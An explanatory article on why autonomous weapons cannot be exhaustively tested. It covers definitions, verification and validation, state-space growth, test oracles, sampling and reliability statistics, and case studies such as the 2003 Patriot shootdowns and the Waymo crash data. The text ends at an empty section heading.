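# Testing autonomous weapons: why tests cannot cover everything and what each software update costs

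## What does it mean to test and verify an autonomous weapon?

An autonomous weapon finds and attacks targets by itself once a person has switched it on. Armed forces have used simple ones for decades. Newer ones often depend on software that engineers trained on examples instead of writing rule by rule. Before such a weapon reaches the troops, its maker and the government buying it test whether it attacks what it should and leaves everything else alone. This is harder than testing a rifle or a piloted aircraft, because software now does much of what a trained person used to do.

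The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), which replaced a 2012 version, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". "Engage" here means attack. A missile that homes in on a ship chosen by its operator is only semi-autonomous, however advanced its guidance, because the operator picked the target. A weapon that a person watches and can call off is still autonomous if it needs no further input to attack.

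Ship defence guns such as the American Phalanx fit this definition. They use radar to fire at incoming missiles and aircraft that meet criteria the crew set beforehand, because a person would react too slowly. Some tanks carry a similar system, such as Israel's Trophy, to defend against rockets. Loitering munitions are newer. These small aircraft carry a warhead, circle over an area, look for a target and dive into it. Many leave the choice of target to a remote operator, but outsiders often cannot tell which ones do. Public information does not always establish how far people took part in a particular attack, according to the news explainer *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (Anews, 2026).

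States have not agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon. France reserves the term for systems that can change their own rules of operation, which would exclude ship guns, while some other definitions are broad enough to include land mines. In September 2026, a group of government experts came closer to agreement. The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. It described a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technical components that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by the human operating it. According to a United Nations transcript of the session, the chair called this "a working characterization" based on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers built it for.

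Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) argues that this wording could cover a loose network of sensors, analysis software and launchers whose membership changes from one attack to the next. Testers have to know what belongs to a weapon before they can test it. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) objected that the final text had lost its references to predictability and reliability, which are much of what tests try to establish. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reported that in November the treaty's members gave themselves two more years to develop an instrument, without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

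### One attack, step by step

In an invented example, an army buys a loitering munition to destroy military trucks behind the enemy's front line. It must recognise military trucks and leave all other vehicles alone, including civilian lorries, buses, ambulances and tractors. The operator marks a search area on a map, sets a time limit and launches the munition, and cannot intervene after that. The maker issues a new release every month. A release is one fixed version of the software, including any trained model and its settings.

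Monthly software updates are plausible. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), written mainly for government test teams, allows for weekly or even daily updates. In September 2026 the department, now called the Department of War, ordered its branches to run automated pipelines for delivering software and to connect operational evaluations to them, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy*.

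The guidebook divides an autonomous system's work into four steps taken from a theory of how people decide in combat: observe, orient, decide and act. For the munition, these amount to sensing, classifying, deciding and acting.

**Sensing.** A camera and a heat sensor turn the scene below into numbers, and software filters out noise and steadies the picture. Other sensors measure the munition's position and speed. Dust, low sun or a badly calibrated lens can spoil the data before later steps begin.

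**Classifying.** This step uses an image classifier, a learned program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers that a computer adjusted while working through labelled pictures. For each vehicle in view, it produces a score for "military truck", another for "bus", and so on. Engineers did not write down what a military truck looks like and cannot simply read that from the numbers. Other code follows each vehicle from one video frame to the next and places it on the map.

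**Deciding.** Hand-written rules might permit an attack only if the truck score has stayed above a threshold for several seconds, the vehicle is inside the search area and the time limit has not run out. If two trucks qualify, another rule picks one. Engineers may add runtime assurance, in which a simpler, trusted monitor overrides a complex controller that is about to break a safety limit. The munition's monitor could abort any dive that would end outside the search area.

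**Acting.** A flight controller steers the dive and the fuze arms the warhead. If the tracker loses the vehicle during the dive, the munition should break off the attack.

The guidebook describes a similar mixture in a driverless ground vehicle, where machine learning interprets the camera video, a program of complex rules plans the route, and another component combines their outputs to brake and steer. A weapon can also be autonomous without machine learning, using rules alone.

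An engineer can read the rule that sets the score threshold for an attack and show that the code follows it. But if the system wrongly gives a school bus a high enough score for "military truck", the weapon will attack it even though the code is correct. The Department of Defense warns that delay, noise or miscalibration in one step can cause larger problems in the others, and that a complete system may fail even when every component works. Testers therefore test each component separately and then the assembled weapon, since some interactions appear only when the components run together.

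### Verification and validation

Verification means checking that a system meets its written specification. Validation means checking that it does what its users need in the conditions where they will use it. The munition's specification might require the classifier to correctly label a certain share of a reference set of pictures. A computer can verify this overnight. Validation means checking whether the munition will hit only the enemy's trucks over real farmland in November.

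A weapon can pass verification and fail validation. Suppose farmers in the region drive old army trucks bought at auction, and the reference set contains no such trucks. The munition could kill a farmer even though its classifier meets its specification. An attack on a person or object that the operator did not mean to attack is an unintended engagement. The US directive exists largely to make failures that lead to unintended engagements less likely and less harmful.

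Gaps like this are hard to close by writing better specifications. The guidebook gives the example of engineers who want a robot arm to pick up a tool without bumping into anything. If they write that the arm shall not contact objects, they contradict the requirement that it grasp the tool, which is itself an object. If they list the objects to avoid, the list will miss some that the arm encounters. If they state only a general aim, the designer has too little to work from. "Shall not attack civilian vehicles" has the same problem, because it does not specify what the munition should do about a city bus full of soldiers.

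Testers also need a test oracle, a way to determine whether the system's response to a test was right. On a test range, testers know the right answer because they parked the vehicles themselves. With footage from a war zone, someone has to judge what each blurred shape was, and may be wrong.

### Who runs which test

The maker's engineers test first, checking components at their desks, in simulators and on trial flights. The Pentagon calls this contractor testing. Developmental tests are meant to find faults and measure progress against the technical requirements while the design can still change. Both the maker and the government run them, and the government's test teams are supposed to be independent. A developmental test of the munition might fly it without a warhead over a range with both army trucks and delivery vans, at dawn and at noon.

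An operational test is a government trial of the weapon in realistic conditions, usually with the troops who will use it. It checks whether tired soldiers who are short of time can carry out their mission with the weapon against people playing an enemy who hides. Most validation happens in these tests, although good programmes begin it much earlier.

A regression test repeats an earlier test after a change to see whether something that worked before has broken. The earlier test can be a contractor, developmental or operational test. In practice the maker automates as many regression tests as possible and runs them on each new release, and government testers may repeat some of their own. Each month the munition's new software would classify the old pictures and fly the old simulated missions again. If it attacks a van that last month's release did not attack, the change has broken something.

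Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a weapons review, a separate legal check of whether using a new weapon would be unlawful. Lawyers cannot judge that without knowing how the weapon behaves, and for an autonomous weapon much of that knowledge has to come from tests.

Traditionally, each of these activities ended before the next began, and the results informed a few large decisions, such as whether to buy the weapon. The Department of Defense now wants testing to run continuously from early research until long after the weapon enters service. It admits that the speed of testing conflicts with its quality. Testers must report quickly enough to be useful to people who constantly update software, and carefully enough to be believed.

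### What the operator used to do

A soldier steering a similar munition by video link might see a military truck, then children climbing out of the back, and turn the munition away. Nobody has to foresee this situation, write a requirement for it or test for it, because the army can count on a person to notice the children.

Plans for using a weapon have traditionally left many assumptions unstated because people could infer them, according to the guidebook. For an autonomous system, someone must spell out those assumptions for the designers and testers. The operator's routine "sanity check" on odd information may also disappear. The Department of Defense concludes that responsibility for safety shifts from the user to the designer, developer and tester.

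The same guidebook acknowledges that in missile defence, operators may have too little time for useful judgement, and may trust the machine blindly or refuse to trust it at all. With an autonomous weapon, a person still chooses where and when to launch, and can refuse to launch near a town. But that person may not know precisely which target the weapon will strike, or when and where, as Anews points out. The decision to launch therefore depends on a prediction of what the weapon will do, and the evidence for that prediction comes largely from tests.

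### Too many situations, changing software, limited money

Even with one fixed software release, the munition can meet far more situations than anyone could test. Weather, light, terrain, paint, mud and traffic combine with one another and with whatever the software has stored at that moment. The set of all combinations of external conditions and internal software states is the system's state space, and testers can only sample it. A sensible sample follows the operational profile, the range of situations a system meets in use and how often each occurs. Testers can use such a sample to try to estimate the failure probability per use, the chance that the system fails on a randomly chosen use. In war, testers must partly guess the profile, and an enemy who learns what the munition looks for will deliberately change the situations it meets.

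The software will also change. If the army tests the March release and fires the June release, somebody has to show that the March results still apply. Engineers try to do this with change impact analysis, in which they work out which parts of a system a change can affect and decide what to test again. But new training can alter the classifier's scores even for vehicles that the update was not meant to affect. According to the Department of Defense, traditional military purchasing is based on the assumption that a system stays the same after deployment and needs no more testing.

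Testing an autonomous weapon takes money and time. A live trial needs a range, a crew, instruments and vehicles to serve as targets, and it sometimes destroys the munition. Many American ranges date from an earlier generation of weapons and lack the automated tools that autonomous systems require, so the services must also pay to modernise them. When new software is released every month, each extra week that testers spend on the March version leaves them one week less for April's.

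## Why can testers not try every situation?

Even if only 20 things mattered about the truck-hunting munition's mission, such as the height of the sun, cloud, haze, wind, snow, ground cover, the angle of approach, the colour of the truck and the mud on it, testers could not try every combination. If five settings of each were enough, so that haze was absent, light, moderate, heavy or total, there would be 5^20 combinations, or about 95 trillion. A simulator that ran a thousand missions a second would need about 3,000 years to try them all.

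To finish the list before the next monthly release, the army's simulators would have to run about 37 million missions a second. Even with a thousand such simulators, the list would take three years, and adding five more factors with five settings each would raise that to more than 9,000 years.

The Department of Defense gives a somewhat smaller count. Its guidebook lists factors under weather, terrain, background clutter, enemy actions and friendly forces, and estimates that an autonomous system could easily meet "billions to trillions of combinations". At a thousand tests a second, a billion takes 12 days and a trillion takes 32 years. One computer could handle the low end, and the guidebook predicts that fast simulation on powerful machines will examine trillions of scenarios. So if simulated missions are accepted as evidence, a large count does not by itself make complete testing impossible.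 The greater difficulty is that both counts are far too low, because they include only the factors somebody thought to list, each reduced to a few settings.

The munition's classifier works on pictures, and pictures are much more numerous. A black-and-white image 100 pixels wide and 100 high, with 256 shades of grey, can take 256^10,000 forms. That number has about 24,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. Nearly all of these images look like static, and no camera will record them. But nobody can specify which of the rest count as "farmland in November", so nobody can list the ones worth testing. Learned systems will therefore probably meet states in service that they have never met before, and will have to act anyway (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023, *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*).

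### What the count leaves out

Haze, distance, sun angle and speed vary continuously, so there are always untested values between any two tested ones. This matters little if the system behaves much the same at the values in between. Engineers can often assume that of a mechanical part, but not of a classifier. Ellis and colleagues call learned models brittle because sensor noise or a small deliberate change to the input can disrupt their output.

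The order and timing of events matter too. Ten events can happen in more than 3.6 million different orders, and the time between them can also vary. If a truck drives under trees and comes out beside a bus, the tracker may attach the truck's label to the bus. If the two vehicles meet in the open and then drive under the trees, the tracker has seen both clearly and may still label them correctly. A list that records only whether trees and a bus were present counts these as one situation.

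The example also shows that the software's memory is part of the situation. Each yes-or-no value that the munition stores can double the number of states, so 40 such values can give more than a trillion states for a single scene on the ground. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, called this growth a "state-space explosion" in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*. They considered the combinations of current inputs, memory contents, mission contexts and possible courses of action, and concluded that testers could never try even a representative sample. The munition in the example does not learn in flight, but some systems go on learning after deployment. The same input can then lead to different results on different days, as Song, Engström and Runeson (2021) observe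 in *Concepts in Testing of Autonomous Systems*.

If one munition can be in a million states, two flying together can be in a million million. Machines with the same design and training are also likely to fail in the same way, and Sparrow and colleagues warn that such failures could affect a whole force at once. Ten copies of one classifier with nearly the same view of a strange vehicle will probably make the same mistake, whereas ten soldiers might reach different conclusions.

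Finally, an enemy can deliberately look for situations the tests missed. An enemy who captures a munition can test paint, netting and decoys against it until something works, and then use that trick on every truck. A situation so rare in peacetime that the testers reasonably ignored it can become the most common one of the war.

### Who marks the answers?

Every test needs an oracle, which is a person or program that judges whether the response was correct. People do this slowly. If a person needs ten seconds for each result, a million results take about 2,800 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work. This is the test oracle problem, and it gets worse as simulated tests get cheaper.

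A computer can do part of the marking. In a simulation, the computer placed the vehicles, so it can check whether the munition dived at a truck or a tractor. It can also check fixed limits, such as never diving outside the search area. It is harder to judge whether the munition should have attacked a truck with a tractor ten metres away. A computer can assess that only if someone has already written a rule for it.

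Engineers can sometimes test software without knowing the right answer. In metamorphic testing, they change the input in a way that should make no difference and check that the output stays the same. A classifier that labels a picture as a truck should still do so when they mirror the picture or add a little haze. This exposes inconsistent software with little effort, but a classifier that mistakes a certain model of bus for a truck in every version of the picture will pass.

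A system can also respond correctly for the wrong reason. Ellis and colleagues describe a program that appears to have learned to reach a goal square on a grid but has actually learned to go to a green square. Testers will not notice as long as the goal is always green. If every army truck on the test range stands on gravel, the munition may pass every trial by responding to the gravel. Sparrow and colleagues want instruments inside the software that let testers follow its perception, reasoning and choice of action separately, because testers cannot tell from the final outcome which of them went wrong.

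### Why running every line of code is not enough

Programmers have long measured how thorough their tests are by code coverage, the share of a program's lines that ran at least once during testing. This helps them find untested code, but the Department of Defense cautions that code coverage does not necessarily show that a whole autonomous system was tested adequately.

A line of code can work with some values and fail with others. Suppose the munition estimates the time to impact by dividing its distance from the truck by the speed at which it is closing in. That line may run correctly in a thousand tests and fail the first time the closing speed is zero. Lines also run in different combinations. Two well-chosen tests might run every line of a program with 30 independent yes-or-no decisions, but there are more than a billion routes through it.

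Testers learn almost nothing from measuring code coverage on a learned classifier. The program typically carries out the same multiplications and additions on every picture, so one photograph of a truck can run all the code. Coverage is then 100%, but the tester has seen how the classifier responds to only one photograph. The classifier distinguishes a truck from a bus using stored numbers, which coverage does not measure because they are not lines of code.

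The Pentagon's testers use "coverage" differently, to mean the range of input conditions under which they understand the system. This is closer to what a commander wants to know. But this coverage has no natural 100%, because the percentage depends on which conditions somebody listed.

### Systems small enough to test

Some automatic systems do not have this problem. An anti-lock brake decides whether to pump the brakes by comparing a simple sensor reading with a threshold. Sparrow and colleagues list it, along with smart cruise control and hands-free parallel parking, among the systems that traditional testing handles well. These systems all have few inputs. A device with three sensors, each with 100 distinguishable readings, has a million combinations, and at a thousand a second the simulator would finish them in 17 minutes. If the device stores nothing from one moment to the next, that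 is a complete test of its logic.

The exception matters for weapons because designers can sometimes keep a critical part small. The munition's monitor uses little more than a predicted point of impact and the boundary of the search area, so testers can examine it far more completely than the classifier. They still have to check the position sensor that supplies the monitor's input. The monitor also cannot distinguish a truck from a bus inside the search area.

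Small systems also tend to gain functions over time. Sparrow and colleagues say that exhaustive testing eventually stops being feasible as carmakers add sensors and let the software steer and accelerate as well as brake. In 2018 they thought test tools might keep pace with military programmes that added only modest autonomy to existing vehicles.

### What a sample can show

Testers can draw missions at random from the operational profile, much as pollsters question a thousand people to estimate the views of millions. If the munition goes wrong in 50 of 1,000 such missions, the estimated failure probability per use is 5%. The standard error of the estimate is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed failure rate and n is the number of tests. Here it is about 0.7 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3.6% to 6.4%.

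That formula does not include the number of possible situations, so testers learn as much from a thousand random missions when there are 95 trillion possibilities as when there are 95,000. The fact that they cannot try every situation is therefore not, on its own, an argument against testing a sample.

Sparrow and colleagues reject statistical sampling for a different reason: the distributions to sample from are likely to be unknown, even without an enemy. Testers can't sample the missions that a munition will fly in a future war the way a pollster samples from a list of voters, because no list of those missions exists. This is a strong objection to any general claim about how the weapon will perform in combat, but the sample does support a claim about missions like those that the testers drew. The danger is that people will forget this limit. Ellis and colleagues argue that a classifier's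 accuracy on a test set can inspire too much confidence in the same way, because people who rely on it are assuming that most future data will resemble the data already collected.

Testing a sample of situations is also likely to miss rare failures. A fault that affects one mission in 100,000 has only about a 1% chance of appearing in 1,000 random tests. Song and colleagues found the same difficulty with self-driving cars. Several million kilometres of driving might in theory give statistical assurance, but driving that far in real traffic is too expensive, and uncommon errors could still go undetected.

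Testers can instead search for situations in which the system is likely to fail. They can test conditions near the limit of what the system should handle, or use a program to find missions in which the classifier's score comes close to the threshold. Sparrow and colleagues regard an efficient search for problem areas as one key to testing autonomous systems, though perhaps not a sufficient one. Such a search usually finds more faults per test than random sampling does, but it cannot give the failure probability per use because the tester deliberately chose difficult missions.

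Armed forces already accept some weapons without direct statistical proof. They field systems that contain explosives after analysts have put the chance of a catastrophic failure below one in a million or one in ten million. Sparrow and colleagues note that testing for probabilities that low is not feasible, so analysts base their confidence on many kinds of evidence combined. For explosives, they can draw on well-understood chemistry and mechanics, but no comparable theory predicts how a classifier will respond to a new picture.

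### Testing pairs instead of everything

If one or two conditions are enough to cause most failures, testers can skip most of the 95 trillion combinations. Suppose a munition has trouble only when snow and low sun occur together. Any mission with both will expose the fault, whatever the other 18 factors are. Combinatorial testing therefore covers many small combinations in each test.

A small case shows the method. Take three yes-or-no factors: snow on the ground, dusk, and a trailer behind the truck. They have eight combinations, but four missions are enough to include every pair of settings:

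| Mission | Snow | Dusk | Trailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | no |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of yes and no. A fault that needs both snow and dusk appears in mission 4, but a fault that also needs a trailer does not appear in any mission.

Covering only pairs saves far more missions when there are more factors. Twenty factors with five settings each contain 190 pairs of factors and 4,750 pairs of settings. Each mission covers 190 pairs of settings, so at least 25 missions are needed, and in practice well under a hundred are enough. A determined army could fly that many. For six factors at a time, there are about 606 million combinations of settings. Covering them takes at least 15,625 missions and in practice several times more, which is too many to fly but takes the simulator only minutes. The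 number of tests grows roughly as v^t × log n, where v is the number of settings, t the size of the combinations and n the number of factors, so it rises slowly as factors are added but steeply as the combinations get larger.

Whether testing small combinations of conditions is enough depends on how many conditions must coincide to cause a failure. Richard Kuhn, Dolores Wallace and Albert Gallo counted them in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), a study associated with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), using failure records for medical devices, a web browser, a web server and a NASA database. One or two conditions triggered 97% of the failures in the medical devices, 93% in the NASA database, 76% in the browser and 70% in the server. No recorded failure needed more than six.

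This is good evidence for ordinary software, but it comes from failures that people noticed and managed to explain. A fault that needs ten conditions would rarely occur and might never enter the records. A plausible reason for the pattern is that programmers write decisions such as "if the vehicle is inside the area and the time limit has not run out", and each decision usually mentions only a few variables.

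A classifier adds up contributions from thousands of pixels instead of checking such short conditions, so many small effects can together push a bus over the threshold for "military truck" even if none would do so alone. The method also needs a list of factors, and a failure may depend on a texture or a shadow that nobody listed. Even a listed setting such as "moderate haze, low sun, muddy truck" describes countless different pictures, and a classifier that gets one of them right may get another wrong. One test would be enough for hand-written rules that take those settings directly as inputs.

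Combinatorial tests remain useful for the munition's hand-written rules, and they make a test team less likely to test snow only at noon. The Department of Defense recommends statistical test design as an efficient way to improve coverage. Sparrow and colleagues argue that such methods cannot guarantee adequate coverage for complex autonomous systems, because small changes in input can have disproportionate effects. They can both be right, because these methods can get more from a limited number of tests without proving that the coverage is adequate.

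### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries, whose main task was to shoot down ballistic missiles, destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three crew members. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reported after an inquiry that the Patriot system had classified one friendly aircraft as a ballistic missile and the other as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars.

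The board found that the system's software, displays and operating rules were poorly suited to the conditions of the war. Patriot ran largely automatically, and the Army had trained its crews to trust the software, which made sense for a heavy missile attack. But in Iraq the batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With some 60 Patriot units in the field, the board estimated that there were millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft, so even a very improbable failure could lead to a shootdown. Two errors are very few among that many flights, but the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called the error rate per engagement unacceptable at 18%, a figure consistent with two aircraft among eleven targets.

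Software was only part of the cause. The radio system that batteries use to check whether an aircraft is friendly performed very poorly. Testing had worked in this respect, because many training exercises had already revealed the problem. The board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Links between Patriot and other air defence systems were also weak, which left some batteries working nearly alone.

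There were also human causes. For 12 years the officers in charge of Patriot fire had trained mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had weakened, according to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The Defense Science Board often lacked the data to establish exact causes, so nobody can say precisely how much of the blame belongs to software and how much to people. The Board recommended giving operators more control, which would itself require new software, displays and training.

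### The F-22s that turned back in 2007

In February 2007, twelve American F-22 fighters left Hawaii for Japan on the model's first overseas deployment. The F-22 has a pilot but depends heavily on software. Six of the jets had navigation failures on the way, and the whole squadron turned back, according to Computerwoche's *US Air Force cancels mission after software glitch*. *Raptors arrive at Kadena* (Johnson, 2007), an official Air Force account, attributes the return to a software problem that affected navigation. The jets reached Japan about a week later with the problem corrected, and The Honolulu Advertiser's *Raptor glitches being fixed* (2007) reported that the Air Force was making repairs across roughly 87 aircraft.

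The usual account is that the F-22s' software failed when the jets crossed the international date line. This rests mainly on a retired general's remarks on CNN, which Defense Industry Daily reproduced in *F-22 Squadron Shot Down by the International Date Line*. When FlightGlobal asked about the date line, the Air Force confirmed a navigation software problem but declined to give details. The date line's role is therefore likely but unconfirmed.

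If the explanation is right, the failure came from an extreme value of a single factor, longitude, which jumps from 180 degrees west to 180 degrees east near the date line. If testers had thought to simulate one flight across it, they would probably have found the fault without trying trillions of combinations.

### The Navy's drone boats in 2025

The US Navy's trials of uncrewed boats off California went wrong twice in the summer of 2025. On June 23, a support boat was towing one of the drones out of a harbour when the drone accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. A Navy spokesperson told DefenseScoop that a preliminary investigation found that an "inadvertent command" had started the drone's engine (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*). The Navy did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical fault had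 sent the command.

According to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026), excerpted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), a safety investigation found that an operator on the dock had mistakenly disabled the lock that kept the boat out of autonomous mode. In that mode, the boat had to stay 80 metres from every other object. It was tied to another boat, so it sped up, slowed down and swerved but could not get away. The towboat's captain had no way to take control.

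The accident began with a human mistake that combined autonomous mode with a tow rope, which the designers had relied on the lock to prevent. The 80-metre rule is sensible on open water, and a boat that obeys it could pass any test there. Afterwards the programme added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their mode prominently.

Weeks later, a drone boat stalled during another test. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, a second boat hit its side and vaulted over the deck. Reuters, which obtained videos of the crash, reported that both accidents were caused by a mix of software failure and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the separate autonomy software. That explanation comes from one anonymous person with direct knowledge, and the Navy and the two boatbuilders declined to comment,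 so the public evidence for a software fault is much weaker than it is for the F-22.

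## How much do successful tests prove?

Suppose the munition flies 1,000 missions drawn at random from its operational profile without a failure. A weapon that fails on average once in 2,000 missions has about a 60% chance of achieving the same result. The standard error formula, which worked when 50 missions went wrong, is misleading here because it gives zero, as if the test had proved the weapon perfect.

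Testers therefore ask how bad the weapon could be and still plausibly produce a clean record. If it fails with probability p on each mission, and the missions are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. Testers usually set that chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After 1,000 missions without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the munition's failure probability is about 3 in 1,000.

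The army can also start from a target failure rate and calculate how many test missions it needs. To show with 95% confidence that the munition fails less than once in 1,000 missions, it needs 2,995 missions without a failure (ln 0.05 / ln 0.999). A plan that allows one failure needs about 4,740 missions, and one that allows two needs about 6,300. Testers have to choose the plan before they start, because extending the run after each failure gives a bad weapon extra chances to pass.

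| Target failure probability | Clean trials for 95% confidence | Clean trials for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | about 4.6 million |

"95% confidence" means that a munition that falls short of its reliability target would pass this test at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that the munition has a 95% chance of meeting the target. A munition that fails once in 2,000 missions on average is twice as reliable as the army asked for, yet it has only a 22% chance of passing the test by completing 2,995 missions without a failure. To be fairly sure of passing, the maker needs a weapon at least ten times better than the target.

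### From thousands of trials to a million years

Stricter targets need proportionally more trials, and the strictest need more than anyone could run. In 1993, Butler and Finelli at NASA calculated this for aircraft-control software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They used a common requirement, a failure probability of 10^-9 (one in a billion) over a 10-hour mission. A system that just meets it runs for an average of 10 billion hours before failing, so a tester with one copy would expect to wait about 1.1 million years for the first failure. Running ten copies side by side would cut that to about 114,000 years, and running 10,000 would cut it to 114 years, but these systems are so expensive that testers can rarely run more than ten.

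Those are only the average times until a single failure. By the 3/n rule, showing with 95% confidence that one copy meets the requirement would take about three times as long, or 3.4 million years without a failure.

Such requirements are less excessive than they look. A similar aviation standard allows one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite an estimate that a fleet of 1,000 airliners meeting this standard would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each airliner has many critical systems.

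Software can also contain many faults that tests almost never trigger. Littlewood and Strigini describe data from large computer systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Testers would be very unlikely to encounter any particular one, but a program with 5,000 such faults would fail about once a year.

Butler and Finelli found one exception, for systems that rarely receive input. A flight controller may receive ten inputs a second, which gives it 360,000 chances to fail on a 10-hour flight, while a system that receives one input a month has far fewer. If testers could run each of the slow system's inputs in a tenth of a second, they would expect to wait only 16 days for a failure, even if the chance of failure in 10 hours of operation were one in a billion. Butler and Finelli thought this estimate optimistic, because slow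 systems usually need longer to process each input and somebody must check every answer.

The munition partly fits this exception. It flies once, and a simulator that runs a thousand missions a second would finish 2,995 of them in three seconds. For modest reliability targets, the number of trials is an obstacle mainly when the trials have to be real flights. Simulated flights are useful evidence only to the extent that they reproduce what the real munition would do.

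### What other evidence can add

Testers usually know something about a system before they test it. They may know who built it, how the maker checked the design and how earlier products performed. Littlewood and Strigini asked how far such knowledge could make up for missing trials. They used Bayesian statistics, in which a tester starts with a degree of belief and revises it as results come in.

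If a system has run for t₀ hours without failing, a tester who had no opinion of its reliability beforehand should put the chance that it survives another t hours at t₀/(t₀ + t). When t equals t₀, that chance is one half. By the same reasoning, a munition that has completed 2,995 missions without a failure has about an even chance of completing the next 2,995 without one. An army that fires that many in a war should not be surprised by a failure, even if conditions in the war are exactly like those in the test.

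A successful test can strengthen a tester's already strong belief that a system is reliable, but most of that confidence will have existed before the test. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of someone who wants an even chance that a system will run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only a thousand. To reach that level of confidence, the person has to believe almost as much before the test starts. Littlewood and Strigini therefore looked for evidence that could justify such a belief.

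A maker's good record is only limited evidence that its next product will work. If all n of a maker's earlier products met their targets, and the tester knew nothing else, the chance that the next one will do so is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five successes out of five, that is 6/7, which leaves a 14% chance that the next product will miss its target. The formula also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are. An army that has bought five good missiles from a company therefore has even less evidence that the company's first image classifier will work.

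Another approach is to have separate teams write their own versions of the software, which then check each other. If each version failed once in 1,000 times and the failures were independent, both would fail together only once in a million times. But experiments have shown that separately written programs fail together more often than that, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. For example, two classifiers trained by different companies could both mistake a bus half hidden under a tree for an army truck. A second version still helps somewhat, but multiplying the two failure rates doesn't show how much.

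Engineers can build a bridge stronger than it needs to be, but software usually has no equivalent safety margin. A classifier that works in thick haze may still fail in thin haze. Mathematical proofs can rule out some errors, but they apply to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong.

Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining all this evidence would raise confidence somewhat but would not come close to the most demanding targets. They did not claim that extremely reliable software was impossible to build. Telephone switches in the United States had reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, but people knew this only because many switches had been in use for a long time. Littlewood and Strigini advised designing the wider system so that safety does not depend on near-perfect software. Under British nuclear guidance, which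 followed this principle, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands.

### Self-driving cars as a test of the argument

The best-known application of the 3/n rule to autonomous machines is *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. They calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers. Americans were dying on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, so under the 3/n rule the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

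That calculation assumes that the cars cause no deaths. If they killed people at the same rate as human drivers, testers would have to record about 96 deaths to estimate that rate to within 20%. This would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe in this respect by driving them before sale. Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough to check those rates.

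Road data have since borne out both parts of this. By the end of June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. It reported 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas (about 3 instead of 58), and 82% fewer crashes with any injury. An independent check by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), covered about 50 million of the driverless miles. It found 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people normally report to the police. Waymo says it still has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone.

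Waymo's mileage is now close to RAND's 275 million, but it does not settle RAND's question. RAND's figure assumes no deaths and uses a death rate for all American roads, while Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways and its cities get hardly any snow. Even so, the results are a reason not to read *Driving to Safety* too pessimistically. Testers need much less driving to show that a machine is better than its benchmark when the margin is large, as it was for injuries with Waymo's cars.

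An army would struggle to copy this. Waymo collected these miles while carrying passengers, after it had used other methods to judge the cars safe enough to release. A loitering munition has no everyday use that would build up a similar record. Even for driverless cars, some of the necessary data is missing. According to IIHS, Waymo's competitors do not disclose how many driverless miles they travel, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. For a weapon, somebody would have to count every launch in a war and find out what each munition hit.

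### When the enemy chooses the missions

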